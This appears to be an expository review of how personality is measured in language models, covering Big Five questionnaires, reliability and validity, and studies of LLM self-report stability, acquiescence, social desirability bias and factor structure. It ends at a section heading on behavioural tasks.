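# Measuring personality in language models: questionnaires, conversation and stored memory

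## What is being measured, and in whom

A language model is a program that continues text. The chat assistants that companies build on such models each have a recognisable manner. One is wordy, another is cautious, and another is quick to agree. To describe that manner, researchers have mostly borrowed the tools of personality psychology. They give the model a questionnaire written for people, have it rate how well each statement fits, and average the ratings into scores for broad traits such as extraversion or agreeableness. The scores are easy to collect, but it is much less clear how closely they match how the model behaves when it holds a conversation, makes a choice or works from stored notes.

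In one example from *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to play Ethan, a very disagreeable 29-year-old man. Ethan filled in a questionnaire about himself and scored 1.7 for agreeableness on a scale of 1 to 5. Fifteen other characters, also played by GPT-4o, talked with Ethan and then filled in the same questionnaire about him, and their ratings averaged 3.0. Ethan's prompt still included the adjectives that made him disagreeable when he rated himself, whereas the observers had only the conversations to go on.

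Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. At this stage the model can continue a love letter or a tax form, but it has no settled manner. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers that raters prefer. The default assistant is the character that results when nobody has assigned another. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to instruct the model, and a researcher can use it to assign a character like Ethan. The context window is the text the model can take into account while it writes, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents. Ordinary use doesn't change the model itself, so an assistant "remembers" a user from last week only because software saved some text, called stored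 memory, and put it back into the context window.

### The Big Five and their questionnaires

English has 17,953 words for personality traits, according to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder. Many of them overlap. When people rate themselves or each other on such words, the ratings move in clusters (someone who scores high on "talkative" tends to score high on "energetic" too), and psychologists have largely settled on five. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, cover the history and measurement of the scheme. The five traits are:

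- openness: imagination, curiosity, a taste for variety
- conscientiousness: being organised, dependable and goal-oriented
- extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy
- agreeableness: kindness, cooperation, trust in others
- neuroticism: a tendency to anxiety and swings of mood (some questionnaires score the opposite pole and call it emotional stability)

Studies of language models often use three families of questionnaire. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 short phrases that complete the stem "I see myself as someone who...". Its successor, the BFI-2, has 60 items and divides each trait into three narrower facets. The IPIP-NEO takes its statements from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection, and its 120-item version covers 30 facets. Huang and Hadfi used a shorter set of 50 statements from the same pool, including one about sympathising with others'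 feelings.

Scoring is simple, except that some items are reversed. *Personality Traits and Further Training* lists two BFI phrases for agreeableness, "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and "tends to find fault with others". The second describes the low end of the trait, so the scorer replaces a rating x on the 1 to 5 scale with 6 − x, and a 4 for fault-finding counts as a 2 for agreeableness. In the BFI-2, according to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, two of the four items in every facet are reversed. Reversal helps offset the tendency of some respondents to agree with nearly anything. A respondent who answers 4 to both phrases scores (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the midpoint, instead of the 4 they would get if both described the high end. A score near 3 can therefore come from someone with a moderate level of the trait, a respondent who agrees with nearly everything,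 or a rater who saw little evidence either way. The last is at least possible for Ethan's observers.

### Four views and three subjects

A view is a way of measuring a trait. A questionnaire is one view. A task is another, in which the researcher sets up a choice and counts the model's choices. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, for example, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had models play a card game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the conversation view, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that rates another model's output) reads what the model wrote and rates the character behind it. Tasks and conversations both show expressed personality, the traits that an observer or a scoring rule can find in the model's output. In the memory view, the researcher measures the trait from stored text, such as an assistant's notes about a user or an agent's record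 of its own past.

It also matters whose trait is being measured. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put each questionnaire item to each model in a fresh conversation, with a minimal system prompt about the reply format, so those scores describe default assistants. Ethan's score of 1.7 describes a persona assigned by prompt, not how agreeable GPT-4o is by default. The trait can also be the user's. When an assistant records that a customer is anxious or sociable, the natural check is to ask that customer or people who know them.

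Stored memory makes it easy to confuse the user's personality with the model's. Suppose an assistant has kept the note "Anna worries about deadlines and likes to be reassured". The note describes Anna's neuroticism and may be right or wrong about her. In the next session, the software puts the note back into the context window, and the assistant may write more soothingly because of it. An observer who rates that session would then find the assistant warmer and, if unaware of the note, would naturally attribute the warmth to the model's own character.

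### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the evidence on whether views agree comes as correlation coefficients, written r, which range from −1 to +1. The coefficient is positive when cases that are high on one measure tend to be high on the other, negative when they tend to be low on the other, and near zero when one measure doesn't help predict the other. For a sense of scale, W. W. Norton's chapter gives the correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature as −.34. That relationship is real and well known, but it has many exceptions.

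A constant gap between two measures doesn't affect their correlation. If observers rated every character in a simulation exactly 1.3 points above its self-rating, as they did with Ethan, the self-ratings and observer ratings would correlate perfectly but differ for every character. Agreement on the order of characters is therefore separate from agreement on the level of their ratings, and a single example like Ethan is evidence only about the level.

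Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it or compares its two halves. Researchers often report it as Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items of a scale agree more with each other and as the scale gets longer. The two-item conscientiousness scale in *Personality Traits and Further Training* has an alpha of .43, while Contreras's scales, with 10 to 29 items each, reach at least .93. High reliability does not make a measure valid. Measuring someone's head with a tape gives nearly the same number every time, but that number doesn't show how agreeable they are.

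Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can be expected to correlate. Because of random error, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .90 and a task has a reliability of .30, the limit is √(.90 × .30), or about .52, even if both measure exactly the same trait.

Validity is whether a score measures the intended trait. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait, for example when people who call themselves kind also strike their colleagues as kind. Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of different traits, so people's ratings of their own kindness should not predict how well organised their colleagues find them. *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* shows both in one set of correlations between people's self-ratings and their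 colleagues' ratings of them.

| Self-rating | Colleagues: extraversion | agreeableness | conscientiousness | neuroticism | openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .53 | −.02 | −.25 | −.22 | .32 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .38 | .05 | −.10 | −.08 |

Self-rated agreeableness shows the expected pattern, correlating .38 with colleagues' ratings of agreeableness and at most .10 in absolute value with their ratings of other traits. Self-rated extraversion correlates more strongly with colleagues' ratings of the same trait, but it is less distinct from other traits, since colleagues also rate self-described extraverts as somewhat more open and less conscientious. The same source gives a correlation of .72 between self-rated agreeableness on the BFI-2 and on the older BFI. Some of the difference between .72 and .38 is presumably shared method variance, which is agreement that comes from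 how the scores were obtained, in this case by having one person answer similar statements twice.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. W. W. Norton's chapter cites a large survey in which some kinds of tests predicted job performance with an average correlation of .41. With language models, criterion validity is harder to separate from convergent validity, because a researcher can treat the same card game as another measure of caution or as the outcome that a caution score should predict. The calculation is the same either way, but two measures of one trait should agree closely. A score may predict an outcome less well, because outcomes usually have many causes besides the trait.

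### What a correlation runs over

The cases in the Norwegian figures are people, but in studies of language models they may be different models, different settings of one model, or different personas. The meaning of "agreement" depends on which of these is being compared.

Contreras compares models with each other, so agreement would mean that models that describe themselves as more cautious than others also come across as more cautious. This is the closest equivalent to ranking people, and it is what someone choosing between assistants wants to know. But the sample is small. With 25 independent models, two unrelated measures will correlate beyond ±.40 about one time in twenty, and a true correlation of .20 would be easy to miss. The 25 models also come from only 17 developers, and models from the same developer may resemble each other, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

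Kocielnik and colleagues test one model at a time. They vary the temperature (the setting for how much randomness goes into each choice of word), the random seed and the wording of the system prompt, which gives about 54 observations per model and task. Agreement here means that the model's behaviour shifts when its self-rating shifts, which can differ from the everyday sense of the word. A model that always called itself cautious and always acted cautiously would show no correlation, since nothing varies. The human counterpart is following one person over many days, which gives much less stable results. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, cites a study in which people's general dispositions had a stability of around .80, and their personal patterns of reacting to particular situations about .30. A correlation from within one model is therefore only loosely comparable to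 a benchmark that comes from ranking different people, although Kocielnik and colleagues treat the two as directly comparable.

Huang and Hadfi compare 100 personas, all played by the same model, with each trait set at one of six levels. Agreement between the questionnaire and conversation here means that the model follows its instructions in both. Personas ranging from very disagreeable to very agreeable will also tend to produce larger correlations than default assistants that are all fairly polite, just as height predicts success at basketball better across a whole school than within the school team. A high correlation across personas and a negligible one across default assistants can therefore both be correct for the same questionnaire.

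### How well traits predict what people do

A low correlation in a language model means little without a human figure to compare it with. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient", as Funder quotes him, for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding when they compared a questionnaire score with something other than another questionnaire. He concluded that behaviour varies too much from one situation to the next for broad traits to describe people accurately. According to Mischel's later history, *Integrative Science of the Person*, the psychologist Newcomb had kept daily records of behaviour decades earlier, found an average correlation across situations of about .14, and ended up changing fields.

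Kocielnik and colleagues use the low end of Mischel's range as their benchmark, which is that broad traits in people rarely predict a specific behaviour at more than about r = .20. Intentions to do one particular thing predict it better, at about .47 in research on the Theory of Planned Behavior. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior* reports a study that selected, from 200 everyday activities, the ten most strongly correlated with each trait. Even for these activities, which people reported themselves, the correlations averaged .18 for emotional stability and .36 for extraversion. In a meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, self-control questionnaires correlated only .10 with laboratory tasks meant to test the mental functions behind self-control. One suggested reason is that the tasks are unreliable. The .10 figure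 may be the most relevant to language models, since many of their "behaviours" are also short artificial tasks.

Defenders of traits replied that such correlations are more useful than they look. Later work raised Mischel's ceiling to .40, and W. W. Norton's chapter converts that figure into predictive accuracy. When two outcomes are equally common, a trait score with r = .40 would correctly predict which one a person will show about 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The calculation adds half the correlation to one half, so r = .20 gives 60 percent. The effect of the situation, Mischel's preferred explanation, is also modest. Across social psychology experiments, the typical effect of changing the situation is equivalent to r = .21.

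The stronger reply concerns averaging. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which people carried a small computer for a few weeks and rated their own current behaviour several times a day. In earlier research, behaviour in one situation had correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about .3 to .4. A person's average for one week, however, correlated with the average for another week at about .9. A standard formula shows how both can be true. If single occasions correlate at r, then averages over k occasions correlate at

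kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .30 and k = 20, this comes to 6 / 6.7, or .90. The chance effects of each occasion largely cancel out, leaving what is typical of the person.

The .9 relates people's behaviour in one week to their behaviour in another, and in Fleeson's studies people rated both weeks themselves. It does not measure the accuracy of a personality questionnaire. A questionnaire also predicts behaviour better when the behaviour is averaged over many acts, but the gain is smaller. If its score correlates .20 with any single act, and the acts correlate .30 with each other, its correlation with the average of twenty acts is .20 × √(20 / 6.7), about .35, and averaging more acts can't raise it above .37. The acts also have to come from different situations. Running one prompt through a model thirty times averages out the randomness in the model's choice of words, but it still samples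 a single situation.

Ratings by other people are a fairer test than single acts, because a colleague or friend has already averaged over some of the person's behavior. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares self-ratings with ratings by people who know the person, in Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples. Average agreement ranged from .32 in the German sample to .47 in the Estonian one. Among individual facets, agreement was high for assertiveness, at .56, and lowest for openness to unfamiliar values, at .32. Huang and Hadfi cite a meta-analysis in which self-ratings and ratings by close acquaintances differed in level by less than .27 of a standard deviation on every Big Five trait.

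The gap between assertiveness and values fits an older pattern. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* summarises work by the psychologists John and Robins, who found that raters agree best on traits that are easy to observe and carry little praise or blame, especially extraversion. Observers can count how often someone speaks up at dinner, but they have to guess at worry or imagination from outward signs. When a trait is flattering, like kindness, or shameful, like dishonesty, self-raters also have a reason to shade their answers, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. But *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* notes that people judge their own less visible traits more accurately than others do, so when a self-rating and an outside rating of human neuroticism disagree,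 the self-rating may well be more accurate.

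## Questionnaire studies: how models are tested and what their scores are worth

A person works through a personality questionnaire once and gives one set of answers. To test a language model, a researcher has to decide how to word the request, how many items to show at once, how to turn the output into a number and how often to repeat the test. Researchers make these choices differently, which explains some of their disagreement about what the scores are worth.

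### Giving a questionnaire to a model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built each prompt from three parts. In the first, they told the model to answer as a person who fits a short description, such as someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, and introduced the statement to rate. The second part was the statement itself, such as "I value cooperation over competition". The third listed the permitted answers, from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate". To measure the default assistant, a researcher leaves out the description.

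Most researchers use the items as psychologists wrote them for people, though items about moods or parties fit a language model poorly. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues also tried items reworded for language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Contreras wrote a new questionnaire for language models.

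Researchers can give the model each item in an empty context window, or give it all the items in one session with its earlier answers visible. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tried both. An empty context keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. A single session is closer to how a person takes a questionnaire, but it lets the model match its new answers to its old ones or repeat the last number it gave. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, listed the items in one long prompt formatted like computer code and asked for all the ratings at once.

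The simplest way to read an answer is to let the model write and have software pick out the number. Some outputs contain no usable number. Peereboom and colleagues collected 401 responses from GPT-4 and dropped 14 that didn't answer the items, and Tosato and colleagues discarded an entire run if a single answer was missing or off the scale. The alternative is to use the probabilities the model assigns to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "1" through "5" and record the most likely, as Serapio-García and colleagues did. This always produces a score, even when the model would have declined to answer in writing.

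Researchers then repeat the test, but for a different purpose than a retest in people. A psychologist tests a group twice, some weeks apart, and correlates the two sets of scores to see whether the same people still score high. A single model has no group to be ranked in, so *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports the mean and variance of each score over 100 runs and leaves out the correlation. When researchers call a model "stable", they usually mean that its scores vary little from run to run.

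Researchers score a model's answers the same way as a person's, including the reversed items, as in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026). The result is a number between 1 and 5 that looks like a person's score. The calculation would not show whether the model had picked its answers at random.

### The strongest case for the method

Serapio-García and colleagues set out to show that the scores are meaningful. They first posted their study in 2023, later extended it to newer models such as GPT-4o, and published a version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They combined 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of listing the answers, for a total of 1,250 combinations. Each combination served as one simulated respondent and rated 419 items: the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI, and 75 items from 11 tests of related matters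 such as mood, aggression and creativity. The study covered 18 models, each giving 523,750 answers, and is still one of the most thorough of its kind.

Since the same 1,250 respondents took every test, Serapio-García and colleagues could check whether those who scored high for extraversion on one questionnaire also did so on the other. For eight of the models, the table gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. The last column is this average minus the average size of the correlations between different traits. The researchers wanted this difference to be at least .40.

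| Model (parameters, in billions) | Post-training | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (62) | no | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM (62) | yes | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM (540) | yes | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 (70) | no | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat (70) | yes | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral Instruct (7) | yes | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | yes | .90 | .48 |

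Post-training makes the largest difference. When Google trained the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to follow instructions, producing Flan-PaLM, the correlation rose from almost nothing to .87. Flan-PaLM's scales also reach reliabilities in the mid to high .90s, while Cronbach's alpha for PaLM ranges from −.55 to .67. Among post-trained models, larger ones generally do better than smaller ones from the same family.

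The scores also correlated with the other 11 tests much as they do in people. Simulated respondents high in agreeableness described themselves as less aggressive, and those high in neuroticism reported more negative moods. For the largest Flan-PaLM, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. Serapio-García and colleagues count this as criterion validity, but the criteria are other questionnaires that the same model filled in under the same description, so they are not outcomes outside the test in the usual sense.

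Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to set the traits through prompts. They took 104 adjectives that mark the high or low end of a trait, such as "talkative" and "silent", and added qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to make nine levels. In eleven of the twelve models, the level in the prompt and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Traits that a prompt didn't target mostly stayed where they were. In one 62-billion-parameter model, median openness stayed at about 3.00 while prompts moved the other four traits up and down. That model's conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more when they weren't the target.

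Models could not produce a correlation of .90 between two differently worded questionnaires if they answered personality items at random or with no grasp of their content. But .90 is suspiciously high. Among people in the Norwegian study, self-rated agreeableness on two versions of the same inventory correlated only .72. People have moods, misread items and remember different occasions, so their answers are less consistent than a model's inferences from a description.

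*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* supports this reading. The study gave 14 models the answers of 272 people to one psychological scale and asked the models to predict the same people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales but exaggerated it, even after a correction for measurement error in the human data. A model can evidently learn from text that anxious people tend to report low moods, and apply this to anyone it is asked to play. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly propose that the abilities behind reading comprehension and instruction-following also produce the coherent personality scores.

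Contreras summarises the correlations of .80 to .90 as agreement with "established human benchmarks", which could mislead a reader, since both scores in each pair come from the model. This design therefore can't separate the trait from shared method variance. The simulated respondents are also personas, so the correlations provide very little evidence about the default assistant. In the experiment with adjectives, a model told that it is extremely talkative needs only to understand the word to agree with statements about talking a lot.

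### How far the scores move when the test changes

Some features of how a questionnaire is administered, such as the order of its items, should not affect the scores. Tosato and colleagues varied several of these features in PERSIST, a study they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. According to the abstract, the study covered 25 open models, from 1 to 685 billion parameters, and collected more than two million responses. They used the 44-item BFI and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. For most of the experiments, they set the temperature to 0 to minimize variation from random word choice.

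To test item order, they shuffled the questions 250 times and calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers to each question across the shuffles. It was smaller in larger models but stayed above 0.3 even in those with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this amounts to an occasional change of one step. A BFI trait score averages about nine items, so its standard deviation would be about 0.3 / √9, or 0.1, if the changes on different items were unrelated. They may well be related, in which case the trait score would vary more.

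Whether a change of 0.1 matters depends on how the score is used. It would barely affect a comparison between a very agreeable persona and a very disagreeable one, but it could easily reverse the order of two default assistants that score 4.4 and 4.5.

Shuffling has an effect only when the model can see its earlier answers, so giving every item an empty context window, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, removes the problem. Rewording the questions can still change the answers. Tosato and colleagues had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing made the answers more variable than shuffling did. In the 19 smaller models, there was no clear difference. The same split appeared when the researchers showed models their own earlier answers to paraphrased questions, which made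 the small models much less consistent and the four large ones more consistent.

Tosato and colleagues also had models reason in writing before answering, and this usually made the answers vary more, although many models assigned higher probabilities to the words they chose. They suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and then answers in line with it. This comparison included two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and used a temperature above 0. Answers to items reworded for language models varied about as much as answers to the originals, so the instability can't be due only to questions about human moods.

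Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but their results do not support so broad a conclusion. They measured only self-reports, the larger models were steadier, and the experiments on paraphrase and history included only four large models. They also note that the larger models' scores are more extreme, which leaves less room to vary on a scale that stops at 5, so some of the added stability may come from the limits of the rating scale.

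The order of the answer options seems to affect scores more than small changes of wording do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and moral views. Reliability was acceptable when the researchers rephrased items slightly or changed the punctuation, but dropped significantly when they reordered the options. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect on personality scores from ChatGPT and Llama models in its review of earlier work.

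*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) explains how a preference for an option's position can be mistaken for a trait. Suppose the risky choice is option B in one problem and option A in the next. A respondent who likes risk picks B and then A, while one who tends to pick the second option regardless of content picks B both times. If the test had only the first problem, or always put the risky choice second, both respondents would give the same answers. Researchers can tell them apart by varying the position of the risky choice and checking whether the answers follow the content.

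The studies so far treat a trait score as a single number. *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) examines how answers within one completed questionnaire vary together. GPT-4o played American and Chinese-American personas and answered the 50 IPIP items in different orders. Randomising the order degraded the average Big Five scores by 21 percent, and the pattern of correlations degraded by 42 percent when the orders didn't match. When the personas shared an order, the pattern recovered to 84 percent, above the 76 percent for the averages. The percentages presumably measure how well one can tell the two personas apart.

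The averages were thus more stable than the correlations, though they also shifted. In Yuan's view, the correlations depend on both the persona and the question order, so they carry information about the persona only when the order is the same. The test covered only one model and two personas, but it bears on any study that infers a personality structure from a model's answers.

### Agreeing with everything, and giving the desirable answer

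Two habits of answering can produce a trait score without the trait. One is agreement with an item regardless of what it says, which psychologists call acquiescence. Sühr and colleagues measured it in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. After flipping the reversed items, they calculated

agreement bias = average of the ordinary items − average of the flipped items.

If a respondent's ratings average 4 on the extraverted statements and 3.5 on the introverted ones, the introverted average becomes 2.5 when flipped, and the bias is the difference between 4 and 2.5, or 1.5. Someone who strongly agrees with everything would have a bias of 4, and a consistent respondent would have one near 0.

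The average bias was close to zero among more than a million people who had taken the questionnaire online. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 reached about 1.5, significantly outside the human distribution. GPT-4's bias of 0.6 was higher than that of 89 percent of the people, which is unusual but not statistically significant. These models are now several generations old, so the sizes of their biases may not apply to current models, but the check is easy enough to run on any model.

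Reversed items fully offset the bias only if a trait has as many of them as ordinary items, and few traits do. With a bias of 1.5 and seven ordinary items out of ten, the score is 0.3 too high. *ActTraitBench* (2026) warns that acquiescence also distorts Cronbach's alpha. If a model leans towards agreement in some runs and away from it in others, its ordinary items rise and fall together and look consistent, while the reversed items, once flipped for scoring, move the opposite way. Alpha is then too high on a scale with few reversed items and too low on a balanced one. This may be one reason PaLM's alpha could fall below zero.

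The other habit is social desirability bias, which Salecha and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the studies since and found the same profile in most of them: high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, low neuroticism, and mixed results for extraversion. In *SAC* (2025), a study of 16 narrower traits, every model averaged at least 4.5 for warmth and emotional stability and at most 2 for anxiety and distrust. People tend to average around 3 on such scales. Tosato and colleagues found that the profile is more pronounced in larger models.

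Post-training is the main suspected cause of models' socially desirable scores. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, and the post-trained versions scored closer to the socially desirable end. This is unsurprising, since raters reward polite, patient and careful answers. The training also makes high average scores hard to interpret. They could be inflated, as they might be for a person who claims to be kind to everyone, or they could accurately describe an assistant that developers trained to be kind to everyone.

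*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) measures how much models distort a persona's answers to look good. The researchers gave models personas with known trait levels, so they had correct answers to compare with. Each persona filled in the questionnaire under instructions to be honest and under instructions to make a good impression. The items were either single statements to rate on the usual scale or pairs of equally flattering statements between which the model had to state a preference. A respondent who wants to look good can rate both "I work hard" and "I am kind" at 5, but can't look better by preferring one statement in a matched pair. The experiment doesn't show how honestly a default assistant answers, because nobody knows its trait levels in advance.

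Models may also rate some items low because the items attribute conscious experience to them. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looked for a common component in the answers of diverse models and had people annotate the items. The component was positively related to items that attribute conscious experience to the respondent and negatively related to socially desirable items, and each property made a separate contribution. Many neuroticism items attribute experience because they are about worry and sadness. A model that rates "worries a lot" at 1 may be describing a calm manner, giving the answer that looks good, or denying that it has feelings.

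### What a factor analysis tests

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. In the simplest version that Sühr and colleagues give, each answer depends on the trait as

X = λW + ε,

where X is the answer to an item, W the respondent's level of the trait, λ the strength of the link between them (the loading), and ε everything else that affects the answer. The questionnaire is invariant if two respondents with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. An extravert in Boston and an equally extraverted person in San Francisco should be equally likely to call themselves talkative. Psychologists check this before they use a questionnaire in a new country. Without it, a 4.5 from a model and a 4.5 from a person need not describe the same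 thing, and the statement that a model is "more agreeable than the average human" has no clear meaning.

Researchers can't observe W directly, so they infer it from the correlations between items. Suppose "talkative" and "energetic" correlate .60, "tidy" and "punctual" also correlate .60, and the correlations across the two pairs are near zero. It takes two underlying variables to explain this pattern. If "talkative" loads .80 on the first variable and "energetic" loads .75, the model predicts a correlation of .80 × .75 = .60 between them, which matches the observed value. Factor analysis looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations among all the items at once.

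An exploratory analysis uses the data to find which items go together. A confirmatory analysis starts from a theory, for example that twelve of the BFI-2 items measure only extraversion, and calculates how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. In human samples, the BFI-2 items form five fairly distinct groups, with reversed items loading in the opposite direction from the others.

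Sühr and colleagues had their three models fill in the BFI-2 a hundred times under each of three conditions: with a persona such as "I love to hike" and an empty context for every item, with a persona in one continuous session, and with no persona but a fixed answer to the first question. No model showed the five blocks in any condition. GPT-4's answers separated ordinary from reversed items to a limited extent, while Llama 2's answers fell into two components when only the first answer was fixed. Without a persona or a fixed answer, the models' answers varied too little to analyze.

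Peereboom and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with 365 British adults on the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire with a sixth trait called honesty-humility, and on a scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. For the other two models, answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common to contain any factor. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and reached no solution for GPT-4. The exploratory analysis found factors, but the first consisted almost entirely of reversed items, which share the direction of their wording.

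The average scores did not show this. On averages alone, GPT-3.5 would have seemed unusually sadistic, because it scored above the human sample on sadistic cruelty. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with the dark traits, between −.33 and −.57. In GPT-3.5 the correlations were positive, around +.41, so higher honesty-humility scores tended to accompany higher dark-trait scores. GPT-4's correlations were in the expected direction, between −.22 and −.24. A researcher who looked only at trait scores might have concluded that the questionnaires work for GPT-4.

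Peereboom and colleagues used no personas, so their 401 responses per model differ only through chance in word choice and the temperature setting. If GPT-4 resembles one person more than a population, this is like having one person fill in the questionnaire 401 times and looking for the structure of human personality in the variation between their answers, where nobody would expect to find it. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the correlations between honesty and the dark traits should still have matched those found in people. That is doubtful, because one respondent's answers need not vary in the same way as answers from different people. The human data were also an imperfect standard, since the confirmatory analysis fitted them only moderately well.

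Sühr and colleagues' personas do supply variation, but a love of hiking is little evidence of conscientiousness, and a hundred completed questionnaires are few for sixty items. *Personality Without Persons?* avoids both problems by testing many different models. Zierahn and colleagues first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories suit language models, and found that the original items did not but that adapted versions could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

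Differences between models made up only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Contreras, however, takes earlier research to have shown that models differ systematically. Both can be right, since a difference can be systematic and still small compared with everything else that affects scores. The scores also did not separate into the five factors. Four of the five traits correlated at .92 or more, so a model that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other three. The four scores behaved like measures of a single trait. Given how post-training shifted the same scores, that trait could well be how far training has pushed a model towards desirable answers.

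Serapio-García and colleagues did find a gap between traits, but they compared personas within one model. Even there, the traits were less distinct than in people. GPT-4o's same-trait correlation of .90 and gap of .48 imply an average correlation of .42 between different traits, and the average for GPT-3.5 Turbo is .56. In the meta-analysis of people that *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* uses to build its personas, the average is about .31, even after a correction for measurement error that raises it. Modern models can keep the Big Five fairly distinct when they play different characters, but their default characters are too alike for the five traits to show up as separate differences.

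### Whether a score needs a trait behind it

*LLMs Aren't Human* extends the objection from statistics to what counts as a personality trait. Zierahn and colleagues list six characteristics that psychologists expect of a trait. It is internal to the individual, stable over time and consistent across situations. It also distinguishes individuals from one another, influences what they do, and aptly summarises their behaviour. They review the literature and find that language models do not fully meet any of the six, and they conclude that the tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality.

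Zierahn and colleagues' evidence is stronger on some points than on others. Their later data give good support for the lack of differences between models. They call the evidence for stability over time insufficient, partly because few studies report a proper retest. Their standard for consistency is strict, since they count it against models that scores change with the prompt and the conversational partner. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that models become more conscientious in work-related tasks and more agreeable when they give emotional support, but most people presumably do the same. Tosato and colleagues found a more serious inconsistency, in which answers change even though the situation stays the same. On apt description, Zierahn and colleagues cite items such as "I am the life of the party", which models often refuse to rate. Their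 later finding that adapted items can suit language models weakens this point.

One reply is that a score can be useful without any human-like trait behind it. A credit score combines payment records to help a bank predict who will repay, and the bank doesn't need to believe in an inner quality of creditworthiness. Similarly, a developer could give a model a questionnaire before and after a change in training and treat a drop in agreeableness as a warning. Zierahn and colleagues also accept that personality tests may capture changeable patterns that matter to the people who work with a model, and may offer a standard vocabulary for describing them, provided that researchers test this rather than assume it.

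A credit score is useful because it predicts repayment. A questionnaire score would also have to predict something to be useful, and the scores of default assistants have a poor record of doing so. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that scores did not reflect how its 17 models behaved in other tasks. Even if the scores were predictive, comparing them with human averages would still require measurement invariance.

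Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a different reply in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about this character in human terms, much as readers call a character in a novel proud or timid without supposing that the book has feelings. If this is right, the objection that a neural network has no human dispositions does not apply, because the questionnaire is about the character. The model's ratings would then be the Assistant's opinion of itself, which, like a person's, has to be checked against behaviour.

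## Experiments that set self-reports against behavioural tasks

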